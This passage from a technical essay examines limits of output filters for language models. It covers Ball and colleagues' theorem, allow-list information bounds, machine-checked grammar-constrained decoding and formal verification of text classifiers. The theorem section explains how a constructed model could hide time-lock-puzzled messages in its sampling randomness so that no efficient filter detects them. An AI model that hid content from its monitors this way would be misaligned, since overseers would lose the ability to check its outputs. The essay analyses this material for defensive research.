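where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Without the primes, the only known method is to start with r and square it t times, taking the remainder each time. The sender can use the primes to replace the enormous exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

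If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender works out that (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60 and that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16, which takes two squarings instead of ten. With numbers this small, the sequence soon repeats and the pattern is easy to spot. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long, and t can run into the billions.

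The result on output filters is Theorem 4 in the preprint and Theorem 2 in the conference version, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. For any language model M whose outputs vary enough, there exist another model M′ and a measure of harm H′ such that:

- H′ rates the outputs of M′ as harmful;
- M′ takes about as long to run as M;
- if time-lock puzzles are secure, no efficient filter can tell the outputs of M′ from ordinary outputs of M.

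"Efficient" here excludes only filters whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle's numbers. The filter may use more computing power than the model, and it may read the prompt as well as the reply.

The proof exploits the randomness in how language models write. A model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a stream of random bits determines which one is chosen. M′ replaces those bits with a puzzle and a message that the puzzle's solution unlocks, both disguised to look random. H′ recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle, reads the message and rates its harm. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the text from M's ordinary output, and blocking gibberish doesn't help because the text is fluent.

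The theorem assumes that repeated squaring has no shortcut. Ball and colleagues note that nobody has proved this, though decades of cryptographic experience support it. A quantum algorithm would break the original time-lock puzzle. Newer designs may resist quantum attacks, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their method works with every kind of time-lock puzzle.

### Is the construction too contrived to matter?

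Ball and colleagues built both the model and the measure of harm for their proof. A shop's customer can be misled by a reply without spending years of computing time on it. The harm in "Every penny you paid is on its way home" depends on the sentence and the order record, and a filter can have access to both. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to determine. As a harder case, they suggest a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. A filter could well miss that harm, but they give no evidence that detecting it is hard in the way that opening a time-lock puzzle is hard.

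In the preprint, Ball and colleagues answer a similar objection to a companion theorem about filters on prompts. That theorem covers filters that run much faster than the model they protect. They concede that its constructed model behaves in a "contrived and deliberately pathological manner", but reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, for instance, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. The precedent is a reason to take such results seriously, but it doesn't show that this weakness will become a real one.

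The conference version offers a better defence. An outside body may have to filter models whose internals it cannot inspect, so its filter should work for every model, and one counterexample is enough to refute such a guarantee. This argument is persuasive for a regulator, but less so for a company filtering a model it trained itself. In the prompt theorem, the malicious model is a new wrapper around an honest one, so the theorem does not show that any given deployed model is vulnerable. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) make this limit explicit in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, one of the theorem's authors. Quanta Magazine made a broader claim, reporting that the results should hold for any alignment system based on filters.

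Ball and colleagues conclude from their theorems that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They want developers to spend at least as much on safety as on capability, and auditors to have access to a model's internals. The output theorem supports the second demand better than the first. It holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model, so matching the model's resources would not solve the problem. Access to internals would help more, because an auditor who could read M′ would find its instructions for making puzzles. In a trained network, though, those instructions would be spread over billions of numbers that nobody can yet read like a program.

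Ball and colleagues also apply the theorem to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others, who want to use AI systems without goals as guardrails. In one version, such a system suggests experiments and a more powerful one checks whether they are safe. Ball and colleagues object that even the stronger system may miss dangerous suggestions, and that if the first system is trustworthy, the second seems unnecessary. But two imperfect checks can catch more than either would alone if they fail on different cases. The theorems rule out a separate judge that is guaranteed to work on every model, but not one that catches most of the harm from the models people actually use. Experiments are needed to measure how much a filter catches.

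### What an allow-list still bounds

An allow-list avoids these difficulties by limiting how much any reply can convey, whatever it means. The unit of information is the bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Let S be anything a reader might want to learn and R a reply chosen from N approved strings. Then

information about S in R ≤ log₂ N bits.

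A sequence of k replies can take at most Nᵏ forms, so it carries at most k × log₂ N bits. The last column below gives the number of replies needed to match the capacity of a 200-character free-text note (about 1,314 bits).

| Approved replies | Bits in 1 reply | Bits in 10 replies | Bits in 1,000 replies | Replies to match one free note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,314 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 43 | 4,322 | 305 |
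| 1,000 | 10.0 | 100 | 9,966 | 132 |

These limits hold for any model, any prompt and any code the model and reader might share. They also explain why the theorem about time-lock puzzles does not apply to a short allow-list. The theorem requires outputs with enough randomness to hide a puzzle, but a choice among twenty replies has at most 4.3 bits.

The shop has to count everything the customer can observe. If "I am unable to answer" is not among the twenty replies, there are 21 possibilities and the limit rises to 4.4 bits. A template with a slot for any amount up to $200, in cents, can add 14.3 bits, more than three times as much as the choice of reply. If the customer can distinguish a fast reply from a slow one, the delay can carry another bit.

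Glukhov and colleagues point out that even two approved replies could convey any text, one bit at a time, if a user could collect enough of them. They infer that an output filter with no gaps could permit only one string. That is right if replies are unlimited, but a shop can limit them. If each customer gets at most 50 replies a day from the list of twenty, no customer can receive more than 216 bits a day, except by using several accounts. A 128-bit password would take at least 30 replies to convey.

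A single bit can be enough to cause harm, so a bound on the information in an output does not bound the harm it can do. Suppose Air Canada's chatbot could only have answered "yes" or "no" to Jake Moffatt's question about the bereavement fare. The wrong answer would have carried at most one bit and could have done the same damage. A long, accurate account of where a parcel has been carries far more information but is harmless.

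Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tried to count only the harmful part. They start with a forbidden question and a set A of forbidden answers, and measure how much more confident the replies h make a reader in those answers:

leakage = Σ p(a | h) × log [p(a | h) / p(a)], summed over the answers a in A.

Here p(a) is the reader's confidence in answer a before seeing the replies, and p(a | h) is their confidence afterwards. A measure of all information would also count cases where the reader becomes certain of a permissible answer, which is not a concern.

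They proved that if a filter keeps the expected leakage of each reply below ε, then k replies leak at most kε, plus a term for the dependence between replies. That term disappears under some conditions, for example if the model's answers are deterministic. One filter that meets the limit sends the model's real reply with probability

t = ε / (largest expected leakage of any reply),

or always, if this ratio exceeds 1. The rest of the time it sends something safe, such as an empty string. Suppose the shop will tolerate one bit of leakage over ten replies, so that ε is 0.1, and the worst reply would leak two bits. Then t is 0.05, and honest customers get a real answer one time in twenty.

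This measure would still miss Air Canada's mistake, because the harm came from a false statement and not from anything the customer learned. It also brings back the original problem of judging what replies mean. To set t, the shop has to make that judgment both when it lists the forbidden answers and when it works out how much any reader could learn about them from the most revealing reply.

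## Machine-checked proofs for grammar-constrained output

Applying a rule about form, such as the shop's limit on digits, doesn't require judging what a reply means. But a proof about the rule is useful only if the program that applies it works correctly, and such programs have often contained mistakes. In November 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego presented what they believe is the first complete machine-checked proof that an algorithm for applying such rules is correct.

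### Masking tokens one step at a time

A program could wait for a finished reply and discard it if it doesn't fit the grammar, but then the model has to start again. Constrained decoding applies the grammar while the model writes:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and to an end-of-stream symbol, which finishes the output.
2. A program called a checker decides which of these the grammar allows next. Its list of decisions is the mask.
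3. The software sets the probability of every masked token to zero and scales up the others until they add up to one, a step called renormalization.
4. It picks a token at random using the new probabilities, adds it to the text and returns to step 1, unless it picked the end-of-stream symbol.

Let w be the tokens so far and v a candidate for the next one, and let m(v) be 1 if the checker allows v and 0 if it doesn't. The new probability is

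p′(v | w) = m(v) × p(v | w) / Σ m(u) × p(u | w),

where the sum runs over all candidates u. In practice, as *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) explains, engines set the raw score of a masked token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Merely lowering the score would leave some chance of picking a forbidden token, a point that Arjmandi (2026), in *GRID*, makes about an engine for generating database queries.

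Suppose the refund shop enforces its schema this way, so that the action must be "refund", "escalate" or "reply". The model has written `{"action": "re` and gives the token "ject" a probability of 0.5, "fund" 0.3 and "ply" 0.2. No permitted action begins with "reject", so the checker masks "ject". Renormalization raises "fund" to 0.6 and "ply" to 0.4. The output will fit the schema, but the most likely action is now to refund the claim instead of rejecting it.

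The checker cannot simply test whether the text so far fits the grammar, because `{"action": "re` is not valid JSON. Arjmandi found this mistake in an early design, which accepted only complete outputs. Whenever no single token was a complete output, the first mask was empty and the model couldn't start. The right test is whether the text can still be completed. Write text(w) for the characters that the tokens w spell out, and L for the set of strings that the grammar permits. Then w is a viable prefix when

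text(wu) is in L for some sequence of further tokens u.

The end-of-stream symbol needs a stricter test, because text(w) itself must be in L.

A checker is sound if every token it allows after a viable prefix keeps the prefix viable. It is complete if it allows every token that keeps the prefix viable. In the example, a complete checker must allow "f" and "fu" as well as "fund", if the vocabulary contains them. An unsound checker can leave the model with no way to complete a valid output, or let it send an invalid one. An incomplete checker blocks valid wording, which is hard to notice because the model writes something else instead.

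Schneider's monitor could only halt a program that was about to break a rule. A sound and complete mask never has to halt the model, since a viable prefix always has a permitted next step. But *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that such a mask doesn't guarantee that the output will end. If a field accepts numbers of any length, the model can add digits until it reaches its length limit, leaving an unfinished object. To prevent this, Arjmandi's engine can reserve enough tokens for the shortest valid ending. In a test with a small model, it had to use the reserve in 706 of 1,000 outputs.

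### Tokens that cross grammatical boundaries

A grammar's rules usually refer to units called terminals, such as numbers, keywords and brackets. A lexer groups characters into terminals, and a parser checks whether the terminals come in a valid order. Language models instead divide text into tokens, and one token may be a whole terminal such as "true", a fragment such as "tru", or two terminals such as "}]". The checker must therefore work out what an unfinished terminal could become, and which further terminals a single token might complete.

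It also has to do this quickly. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, a checker that must finish in the same time has 10 milliseconds per step, or about 78 nanoseconds for each candidate. Engines can save time by doing some of the work before the model starts, but this preparation can itself be slow. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, measured both costs for three engines, including their own, GreatGramma. These are the results for a simplified Java grammar with the Llama 3 vocabulary:

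| Engine | Preparation | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 2.5 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| SynCode | 38 minutes | 49 milliseconds |
| GreatGramma | 2.8 minutes | 25 milliseconds |

Outlines was slow because it tested each candidate token during generation. SynCode precomputed a table of terminal sequences up to a fixed length, including many that no token could produce. GreatGramma precomputes only the sequences that the model's tokens can produce.

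### How GreatGramma builds the mask

Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, illustrate the method with a grammar for sums:

- sum → value, or value "+" sum
- value → number, or "(" sum ")"

It permits "1", "1+2" and "(1+2)+3". Spaces between terminals are allowed and make no difference. The example vocabulary has nine tokens: "1", "2", "12", "+", "(", ")", a space, "1+" and ")+".

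The lexer always makes each terminal as long as possible, so after reading "1" it cannot yet report a number to the parser, because the next character might be "2". It reports the number only when it reads a character that can't extend the number. The lexer is therefore a machine with a fixed number of states, one of which means "partway through a number".

For each lexer state and token, GreatGramma works out which terminals the token would complete, followed by one terminal the lexer could complete next. Bhat and colleagues call this sequence a head. Suppose the lexer is partway through a number (terminal N). The token "+" completes the number and begins a plus sign, so its head is N +. The token "2" only extends the number, so its head is N.

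The parser keeps a stack, adding an item for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. After "1" the stack is empty, and after "(1" it holds one bracket. The lexer and the rest of the parser are in the same state in both cases, so any difference between the two masks comes from the stack:

| Next token | Head | After "1" | After "(1" | Depends on the stack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
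| 2 | N | allowed | allowed | no |
| + | N + | allowed | allowed | no |
| ( | N ( | masked | masked | no |
| ) | N ) | masked | allowed | yes |
| )+ | N ) + | masked | allowed | yes |

After "1", a plus sign is allowed because a number can follow it, as in "1+2". A closing bracket is masked because there is no opening bracket to match, but it is allowed after "(1". The end-of-stream symbol is allowed after "1" because "1" is a complete sum, and it is masked after "(1" because the bracket is still open.

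GreatGramma prepares most of these answers in advance by sorting the heads into three groups for each pair of lexer and parser states:

- If the parser can read a head from an empty stack, it can read that head from any stack, because extra items underneath don't affect its moves. GreatGramma always allows these heads.
- Removing the stack from the parser gives a more permissive machine. If even this machine cannot read a head, no stack will help, so GreatGramma always rejects it.
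- All other heads depend on the stack, and GreatGramma tests them while the model writes.

At each step, GreatGramma starts with the tokens it has already approved for the current states. It then tests the remaining heads against the stack. For each head that passes, it uses a reverse table to find the tokens that produce it. This saves time because many tokens share a head. Here, the tokens "1", "2" and "12" all have the head N, so one test covers all three.

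Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* that, for any token, the combinations of lexer state and parser stack that allow it form a regular language. A finite-state machine can therefore read the stack once and select a precomputed mask. Their engine, PSC, took about 2.5 microseconds per token, but preparing it for SQL took over an hour and about 255 gigabytes of memory with two of the three vocabularies they tested. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) avoids large tables by recomputing the mask on the graphics processor in 7 to 18 microseconds.

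### What the Lean theorem guarantees

Bhat and colleagues rewrote GreatGramma's checker in Lean 4, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof, so a reader doesn't have to trust the person who wrote it. The Lean code has about 9,400 lines, with no skipped proofs and no added axioms.

Let C(w, v) be the checker's decision on token v after the viable prefix w. Under the assumptions listed below, the theorem is:

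- C(w, v) = true exactly when text(wvu) is in L for some sequence of further tokens u.
- C(w, end-of-stream) = true exactly when text(w) is in L.

The filter is sound and complete if it allows a token exactly when the resulting prefix is viable, meaning that it can still be completed to fit the grammar. The empty prefix the model starts with is viable if the grammar permits any output. Each allowed token keeps the prefix viable, and the model can stop only when the text is complete, so every finished output fits the grammar.

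The theorem contains nothing about the model's probabilities, so it holds for any model and any prompt, including one written by an attacker.

The theorem has four assumptions:

- No terminal matches the empty string.
- Every single character is also a token, and no token is empty.
- Neither the lexer nor the parser has dead ends, so every state that either can reach still has some way to finish.
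- The language has a universal separator, a whitespace character that always ends the terminal before it, belongs to no other kind of terminal, and makes no difference to the parser.

The separator matters most. The lexer can produce infinitely many sequences of terminals, but GreatGramma checks only as far as the head. This is safe if the lexer can produce any continuation the parser may need, but without a separator it sometimes can't. For example, if a format requires a plus sign followed by two numbers with nothing between them, the lexer would read "+12" as a plus sign and a single number, so no text could satisfy the rule. A checker that examined only the head would still allow the plus sign, and the model could not then complete a valid output. With a separator, the model can write "+1 2".

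The soundness proof uses the same idea. If the checker allows a token, the parser can read its head. The parser has no dead ends, so some sequence of terminals completes the output. With a separator between those terminals, the lexer will read the text as intended, and the model can write it because every character is a token.

Completeness is easier to prove. In any valid output, the terminals that a token completes, plus the next terminal, form a head that the parser can read. GreatGramma's tables contain that head, so the checker allows the token.

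The separator condition rules out a space for JSON, because quoted strings can contain spaces. Bhat and colleagues use a line break in their JSON example. The shop's refund list, such as "Refund: B42:199, [C07:5]", doesn't meet the condition either, because its grammar fixes the position of every space and permits no other whitespace. The shop could change the format to ignore line breaks between terminals. If it treats each code and each amount as one terminal, the limit on digits would still hold, because a line break only interrupts a run of digits.

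### The end-of-stream bug

When Bhat and colleagues tried to prove that the lexer matched its specification, they found a mistake in Park and colleagues' published construction. The lexer has to accept the end-of-stream symbol at the beginning, in case the grammar permits an empty output. The construction therefore accepted the symbol whenever the lexer was in its start state. But some lexers can return to that state in the middle of a terminal, so the construction could wrongly accept the symbol there.

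The pattern (ab)*a has this problem. It matches any number of "ab" pairs followed by a final "a", so "a" and "aba" are complete terminals but "ab" is not. Its lexer alternates between two states:

| Text so far | Lexer state | Complete terminal? | Published lexer | Corrected lexer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | start | nothing pending | may end | may end |
| a | second | yes | may end | may end |
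| ab | start | no | may end | may not end |
| aba | second | yes | may end | may end |

In the third row, the published lexer accepts the end of the stream and drops the unfinished "ab" without reporting it to the parser. If the terminals before the "ab" already form a valid output, the parser accepts them, and the model can send text that does not fit the grammar. Bhat and colleagues fixed this by giving the lexer a separate start state that it re-enters only after the stream has ended.

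The bug is probably rare in practice. The lexer can return to its start state partway through a terminal only if anything that could begin a new terminal could also continue the unfinished one, because the lexer's state alone determines which continuations it accepts. This isn't true of JSON, for example, where an opening bracket can begin a terminal but can't continue a half-written number. Bhat and colleagues give no practical grammar that triggers the bug.

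Even so, the bug survived in a method designed to be simple. Park and colleagues had built GreatGramma from standard components in about 900 lines of Python and tested it heavily, but acknowledged that they could not guarantee it was free of bugs.

### Errors in other engines

Park and colleagues had found more serious faults in other engines. They wrote five valid programs in each of Go, Java and Python, and had each engine compute a mask at every step. An engine was wrong if it masked the program's next token. SynCode made this error with the Go programs. XGrammar could not compile the Java grammar, and it crashed or ran forever on the other two. Park and colleagues call these "soundness bugs", but under Bhat and colleagues' definitions, masking a valid token is a failure of completeness.

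Some of these results are now out of date. Li and colleagues tested newer versions on 1,000 real programs in each of Java, Go and SQL, and XGrammar handled at least 99.7% correctly in every language. Other engines still had problems:

- Formatron rejected about a third of the SQL programs because it did not accept column aliases, the temporary names that a query gives to columns.
- LLGuidance reported that the Go grammar was too complex.
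- SynCode masked valid tokens so often that Li and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

This test used only valid programs, so it could reveal tokens that an engine wrongly masked but not tokens that it wrongly allowed. The researchers' JSON test could reveal both kinds of error because it included 1,337 valid and 2,072 invalid examples. The engines that completed it scored at least 99.6%.

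Arjmandi's results for JSON were worse. This test used 315 schemas and counted both kinds of error:

| Engine | Schemas it declined to handle | Valid output rejected | Invalid output accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 79 | 0 | 68 |
| LLGuidance | 62 | 3 | 0 |
| XGrammar | 0 | 27 | 37 |

One likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues kept only schemas they had already translated into a correct grammar, whereas in Arjmandi's test, translation errors counted against the engine. Arjmandi, who developed GRID, attributes its 68 errors to value limits that GRID deliberately ignores. The shop's $200 maximum is such a limit, so an engine that also ignores them could accept the schema and then let the model enter $5,000.

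Proofs that no machine has checked can also leave gaps. Arjmandi states GRID's guarantees as propositions with explicit preconditions and pairs them with tests. Random testing nevertheless showed that an earlier version could reuse decisions made for one database on another with different table names. In another case, the engine's pattern for column names did not permit the brackets in a database column called "Official_ratings_(millions)". This broke an unchecked precondition, and the engine reached an empty mask within 100 outputs. GRID now checks the precondition before it starts.

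*Weave of Formal Thought* (Bouayad, 2026) describes an engine as sound and complete for grammars written for Tree-sitter, a widely used parsing tool. But according to an appendix, the engine takes one shortcut that leaves it complete for most programming languages and only "essentially complete" for the rest.

Most of these faults were in the software that applied the grammars, so an auditor reading the grammars would have missed them. An explicit rule makes a guarantee possible, but someone still has to show that the implementation follows the rule. Testing catches many errors, but the proof in Lean exposed one that testing had missed.

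### From a verified checker to a working filter

Bhat and colleagues' theorem applies to any lexer, parser and vocabulary that meet its assumptions, but someone has to prove that they do. Languages in which whitespace carries meaning, such as Python and YAML, may not meet those assumptions. This matters for GreatGramma because Python was one of the three languages in its original tests. Bouayad's engine can handle Python's indentation, but it has no machine-checked proof.

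Bhat and colleagues proved the assumptions for one example, a shallow form of JSON with a small vocabulary. It includes arrays and objects but is far simpler than the formats that production engines handle. Part of the proof for this example relies on a Lean feature that runs compiled code to settle finite cases, so a reader must trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The general theorem does not use this feature.

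The verified program is also too slow for practical use with a large lexer. It searches the lexer's states to find which terminals can come next, but records only the states on its current path. It may therefore explore the same state repeatedly by different routes, and the work can grow exponentially. Bhat and colleagues chose this design to keep the proof clear. A faster search would need its own proof of correctness.

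The theorem doesn't cover the code that companies use for constrained decoding, or even the original GreatGramma, which is a separate Python program. GreatGramma's lexer assumes that every character fits inside one token, but some vocabularies split a character across several. PSC reuses this lexer, and Li and colleagues traced all of PSC's rejections of valid programs to it. The theorem could cover such vocabularies if the lexer worked on bytes, the units that make up characters, and every byte was a token.

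The theorem also does not cover the step from a written grammar to a lexer and parser. Li and colleagues' work shows how easily errors can enter at this step. The SQL grammar they took from SynCode could not parse the word NOT in conditions, so a perfect checker would have masked NOT in valid queries. Their script for turning schemas into grammars also failed on 11 of the 100 schemas in one dataset. For five of these, they found no equivalent that the script could handle, so they enforced only JSON's general rules.

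Verifying a production engine may take less work as AI systems get better at writing proofs. Bhat and colleagues used an AI assistant to help assemble their final proof, though they developed the central arguments themselves. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) covers a method for learning finite-state machines, and an AI coding agent added its main correctness theorems. Lean's kernel checked all the proofs, but people still had to check that the theorems expressed the intended properties.

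Some rules cannot be expressed in any context-free grammar, so this theorem does not cover them. One example is a policy on which columns of each table a database user may read. An SQL query can define its own short names for tables and use them to refer to columns, so enforcing the policy requires matching arbitrary names, which a context-free grammar cannot do. Arjmandi argues that a mask cannot enforce such a policy because a query lists columns before it names the table. But a mask can handle that order alone. If the model has written a column that is permitted only in the orders table, the mask can require that table later in the query. GRID handles rules that a grammar cannot express by checking the finished query with ordinary code.

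The theorem also doesn't cover whether an output is true or appropriate. If the shop used a verified checker, the model that gave "ject" a probability of 0.5 would still have a 60% chance of writing "refund".

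## Attempts to prove properties of learned classifiers

A grammar cannot be used to check whether a promised refund is genuine, so the shop still needs its learned classifier. A classifier is also a program, and researchers have spent about a decade proving properties of small neural networks. For text classifiers, the main difficulty is finding a property that is useful and can be proved.

### What it means to verify a network

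Neural networks work on numbers, so a text classifier first uses an embedding model to convert each sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the embedding model to give similar sentences similar vectors. A vector of m numbers is a point in m-dimensional space, and the rest of the classifier assigns that point to a class, such as "false promise" or "acceptable".

Let N(x) be the class that the network assigns to the vector x. To verify the network for a class c on a region S is to prove that

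N(x) = c for every x in S.

The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each number in the vector. A box contains infinitely many points, so testing them one at a time can never cover it.

Many networks consist of layers of simple units that turn negative numbers into zero. Suppose a toy classifier takes one input x, between −1 and 1, and computes

h₁ = max(x, 0), h₂ = max(−x, 0), score = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

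The filter blocks a text if the score is above zero, and the shop wants proof that it blocks everything in this range. The quickest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of each unit in turn. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Because this bound is below zero, it doesn't prove that the filter blocks every text in the range. The bound is this low because it allows for both units being 1 at once, which cannot happen.

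Splitting the problem into cases gives an exact answer. If x is at least 0, h₂ is 0 and the score is 1.5 − x. If x is at most 0, h₁ is 0 and the score is 1.5 + x. The score is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the classifier blocks every x in the range.

A complete solver always reaches an answer if it has enough time, but each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 128 units could require checking up to 2¹²⁸ cases. Marabou, a complete solver, reduces the work by combining case splits with a standard method for solving linear inequalities. Incomplete tools rely on bounds alone, so they are faster but sometimes return "unknown". Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues write in *NLP Verification* (2024) that interval bounds are usually too loose to prove anything useful about networks with more than ten layers. Tools such as α,β-CROWN use tighter bounds and split cases only where the bounds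 are inconclusive.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Developers of these tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108.

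Most of the networks in the competition are tiny compared with a guard model:

| Network | What it classifies | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, from the competition | sentences | about 4,000 |
| Vision transformers, from the competition | small images | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| VGGNet16, from the competition | photographs | 138 million |
| A guard model built on Llama-3.1-8B | text | about 8 billion |

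The VGGNet16 results overstate what the tools can do, because some of the 18 problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are a better comparison, since guard models are usually transformers. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that transformers are harder to verify because they multiply varying quantities together, which simple linear bounds describe poorly. The competition's designers had shrunk their transformers to make verification feasible. These models had only two or three layers, and the Llama model is about 100,000 times larger. The small transformers classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

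A solver's verdict is also weaker evidence than the Lean proof of GreatGramma's checker. Eight of the thirteen competing tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-place tool gave 94 such answers. Many tools also treat arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

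### Regions with hardly any sentences in them

Every point in a box around a photograph's vector is an image, so a proof about the box is a proof about images. With text, almost no point in the box corresponds to a sentence. An embedding model also converts sentences to vectors but not vectors to sentences, so nobody can list the sentences inside a box. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap.

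Sentences that do fall inside a box may have the wrong meaning. When the researchers asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence omits the question of whether the listener is human. If a box contains the vectors for both sentences, a network proven to treat every point in the box alike must misclassify one of them.

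An auditor could try checking strings directly instead of vectors. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every string. With Llama 3's vocabulary, there are about 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens. Verification becomes practical only when a compact rule, such as a regular pattern, describes the set of inputs, and no such rule describes every way to promise a refund.

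### Small cubes and boxes built from rewordings

Casadio and colleagues measured how the embedding gap affects two filters that a chatbot might need. One recognizes questions such as "Are you a robot?", which some laws require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other recognizes medical questions, so that the chatbot can avoid giving advice. Both filters check what users write, but the same method could apply to a chatbot's replies.

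The robot data has 6,800 sentences, half of them in the class the filter should catch. The medical data has 2,917 queries, 1,417 of them medical. An embedding model with 22 million parameters turned each sentence into a vector, and a small network with 128 hidden units classified vectors of 30 numbers. The small network correctly classified 93.6% of the robot test sentences and 94.5% of the medical ones. The proofs cover only this network and assume nothing about how the embedding model behaves.

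The researchers used three measures:

- Verifiability is the share of regions on which a solver can prove that the network always gives the intended class.
- Generalisability is the share of reworded sentences whose vectors fall inside at least one region.
- Embedding error is the share of regions that contain a sentence from the wrong class.

They first drew a cube around each sentence's vector, letting each number vary by 0.005 or by 0.05. They then replaced the cubes with boxes fitted around a sentence and several rewordings of it. For robot questions, a program made small edits such as deleting a word or changing a verb's tense. For medical questions, a language model called Polyjuice rephrased the whole sentence. The researchers also rotated the axes so that each box fitted more tightly.

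Finally, they trained new networks on the regions themselves. During training, an algorithm searched each region for the point that the network handled worst, and the network learned from that point. The table shows the results:

| Regions | Robot: proved | Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: proved | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ±0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
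| Cubes, ±0.05 | 1.79% | 38.47% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Cubes, ±0.05, after training on them | 18.46% | 38.47% | 62.57% | 28.49% |
| Boxes from rewordings | 11.69% | 47.67% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Boxes from rewordings, after training on them | 45.12% | 47.67% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

(The researchers used ERAN, an incomplete tool, for the smallest cubes and Marabou for the rest.)

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless. The medical ones contained only 10 of 11,209 rewordings. Larger cubes contain far more rewordings but are much harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues call this the verifiability-generalisability trade-off.

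Fitting the boxes to rewordings reduced the trade-off but did not remove it. The robot boxes had about the same volume as the larger cubes but contained more rewordings and were easier to verify. With training, the proved share rose from under 2% to 45%. The medical boxes contained barely more rewordings than the larger cubes, although the proved share more than doubled.

The researchers conclude that knowledge of meaning was the key to successful training. This is clearer for the medical data, where a network trained on plain cubes passed verification on 66% of the fitted boxes, compared with 82% for one trained on the boxes. For robot questions, the figures were 42% and 45%. Simply adding rewordings to the training data cut the medical filter's verified share of the fitted boxes from 62% to 38%.

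### How much the proved regions cover

The generalisability figures in the table include rewordings in regions that failed verification. A later experiment counted only rewordings in proved regions. It used typos, word changes and full rephrasings by the language model Vicuna, and discarded rewordings whose vectors differed too much from the original's. Marabou proved 21.9% of the robot boxes and 73.5% of the medical ones. The proved boxes contained 21.7% of the robot rewordings and 70.6% of the medical ones.

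That probably overstates how well the proofs cover new sentences. The test used 15,530 medical rewordings, the same number that the researchers had generated from the sentences at the centre of the boxes. If these are the same rewordings, nearly all of them fall inside a box by construction. This would explain why the share of rewordings covered is so close to the share of boxes proved.

Better embedding models did not help. With a model of 2.7 billion parameters, at best 11.6% of robot boxes and 24.9% of medical boxes were verified. The model's boxes were vastly larger in volume, which made them harder to verify.

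Training for verifiability also raised the share of robot questions in the test set that the robot filter caught, from 91.3% to 98.9%. But the share of flagged sentences that were robot questions fell from 95.7% to 85.1%, so the filter would interrupt more harmless conversations.

Embedding error was rare. For robot questions, the worst network had three faulty boxes among 3,400, or 0.09%. No medical box contained a known non-medical query. The count of three appears to cover only the roughly 740 proved boxes, so their error rate was closer to 0.4%. One faulty box contained "You a chump", a shortened version of "Are you a chump?" The test could find only errors involving sentences in the data or their rewordings.

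The rewordings were less reliable. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings from the robot data. One judged that 20% no longer belonged to the original class, and the other judged that 24% didn't. They often disagreed about which ones, which suggests that the class boundary is itself unclear.

Casadio and colleagues verify only regions of sentences that the filter should catch, which limits the damage when a region includes a sentence that doesn't belong there. The filter would block a harmless sentence in such a region unnecessarily, whereas if the shop verified a region of acceptable replies, a false promise inside it would be certain to pass.

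Such a proof also has limited use while the filter is running. To check whether a new reply falls inside a proved box, the shop has to compute the reply's vector, and by then it can run the classifier itself. The proof is more useful before the filter runs, as evidence about wordings close to known examples.

### Verifying only the last layer of a guard model

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, present what they describe as the first formal safety analysis of guard models. They trained three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. To avoid the problem of size, they verified only the last layer, which takes a vector x that summarises the whole text and computes

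score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

The w's and b are fixed numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of scores. If each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest possible value before squeezing is

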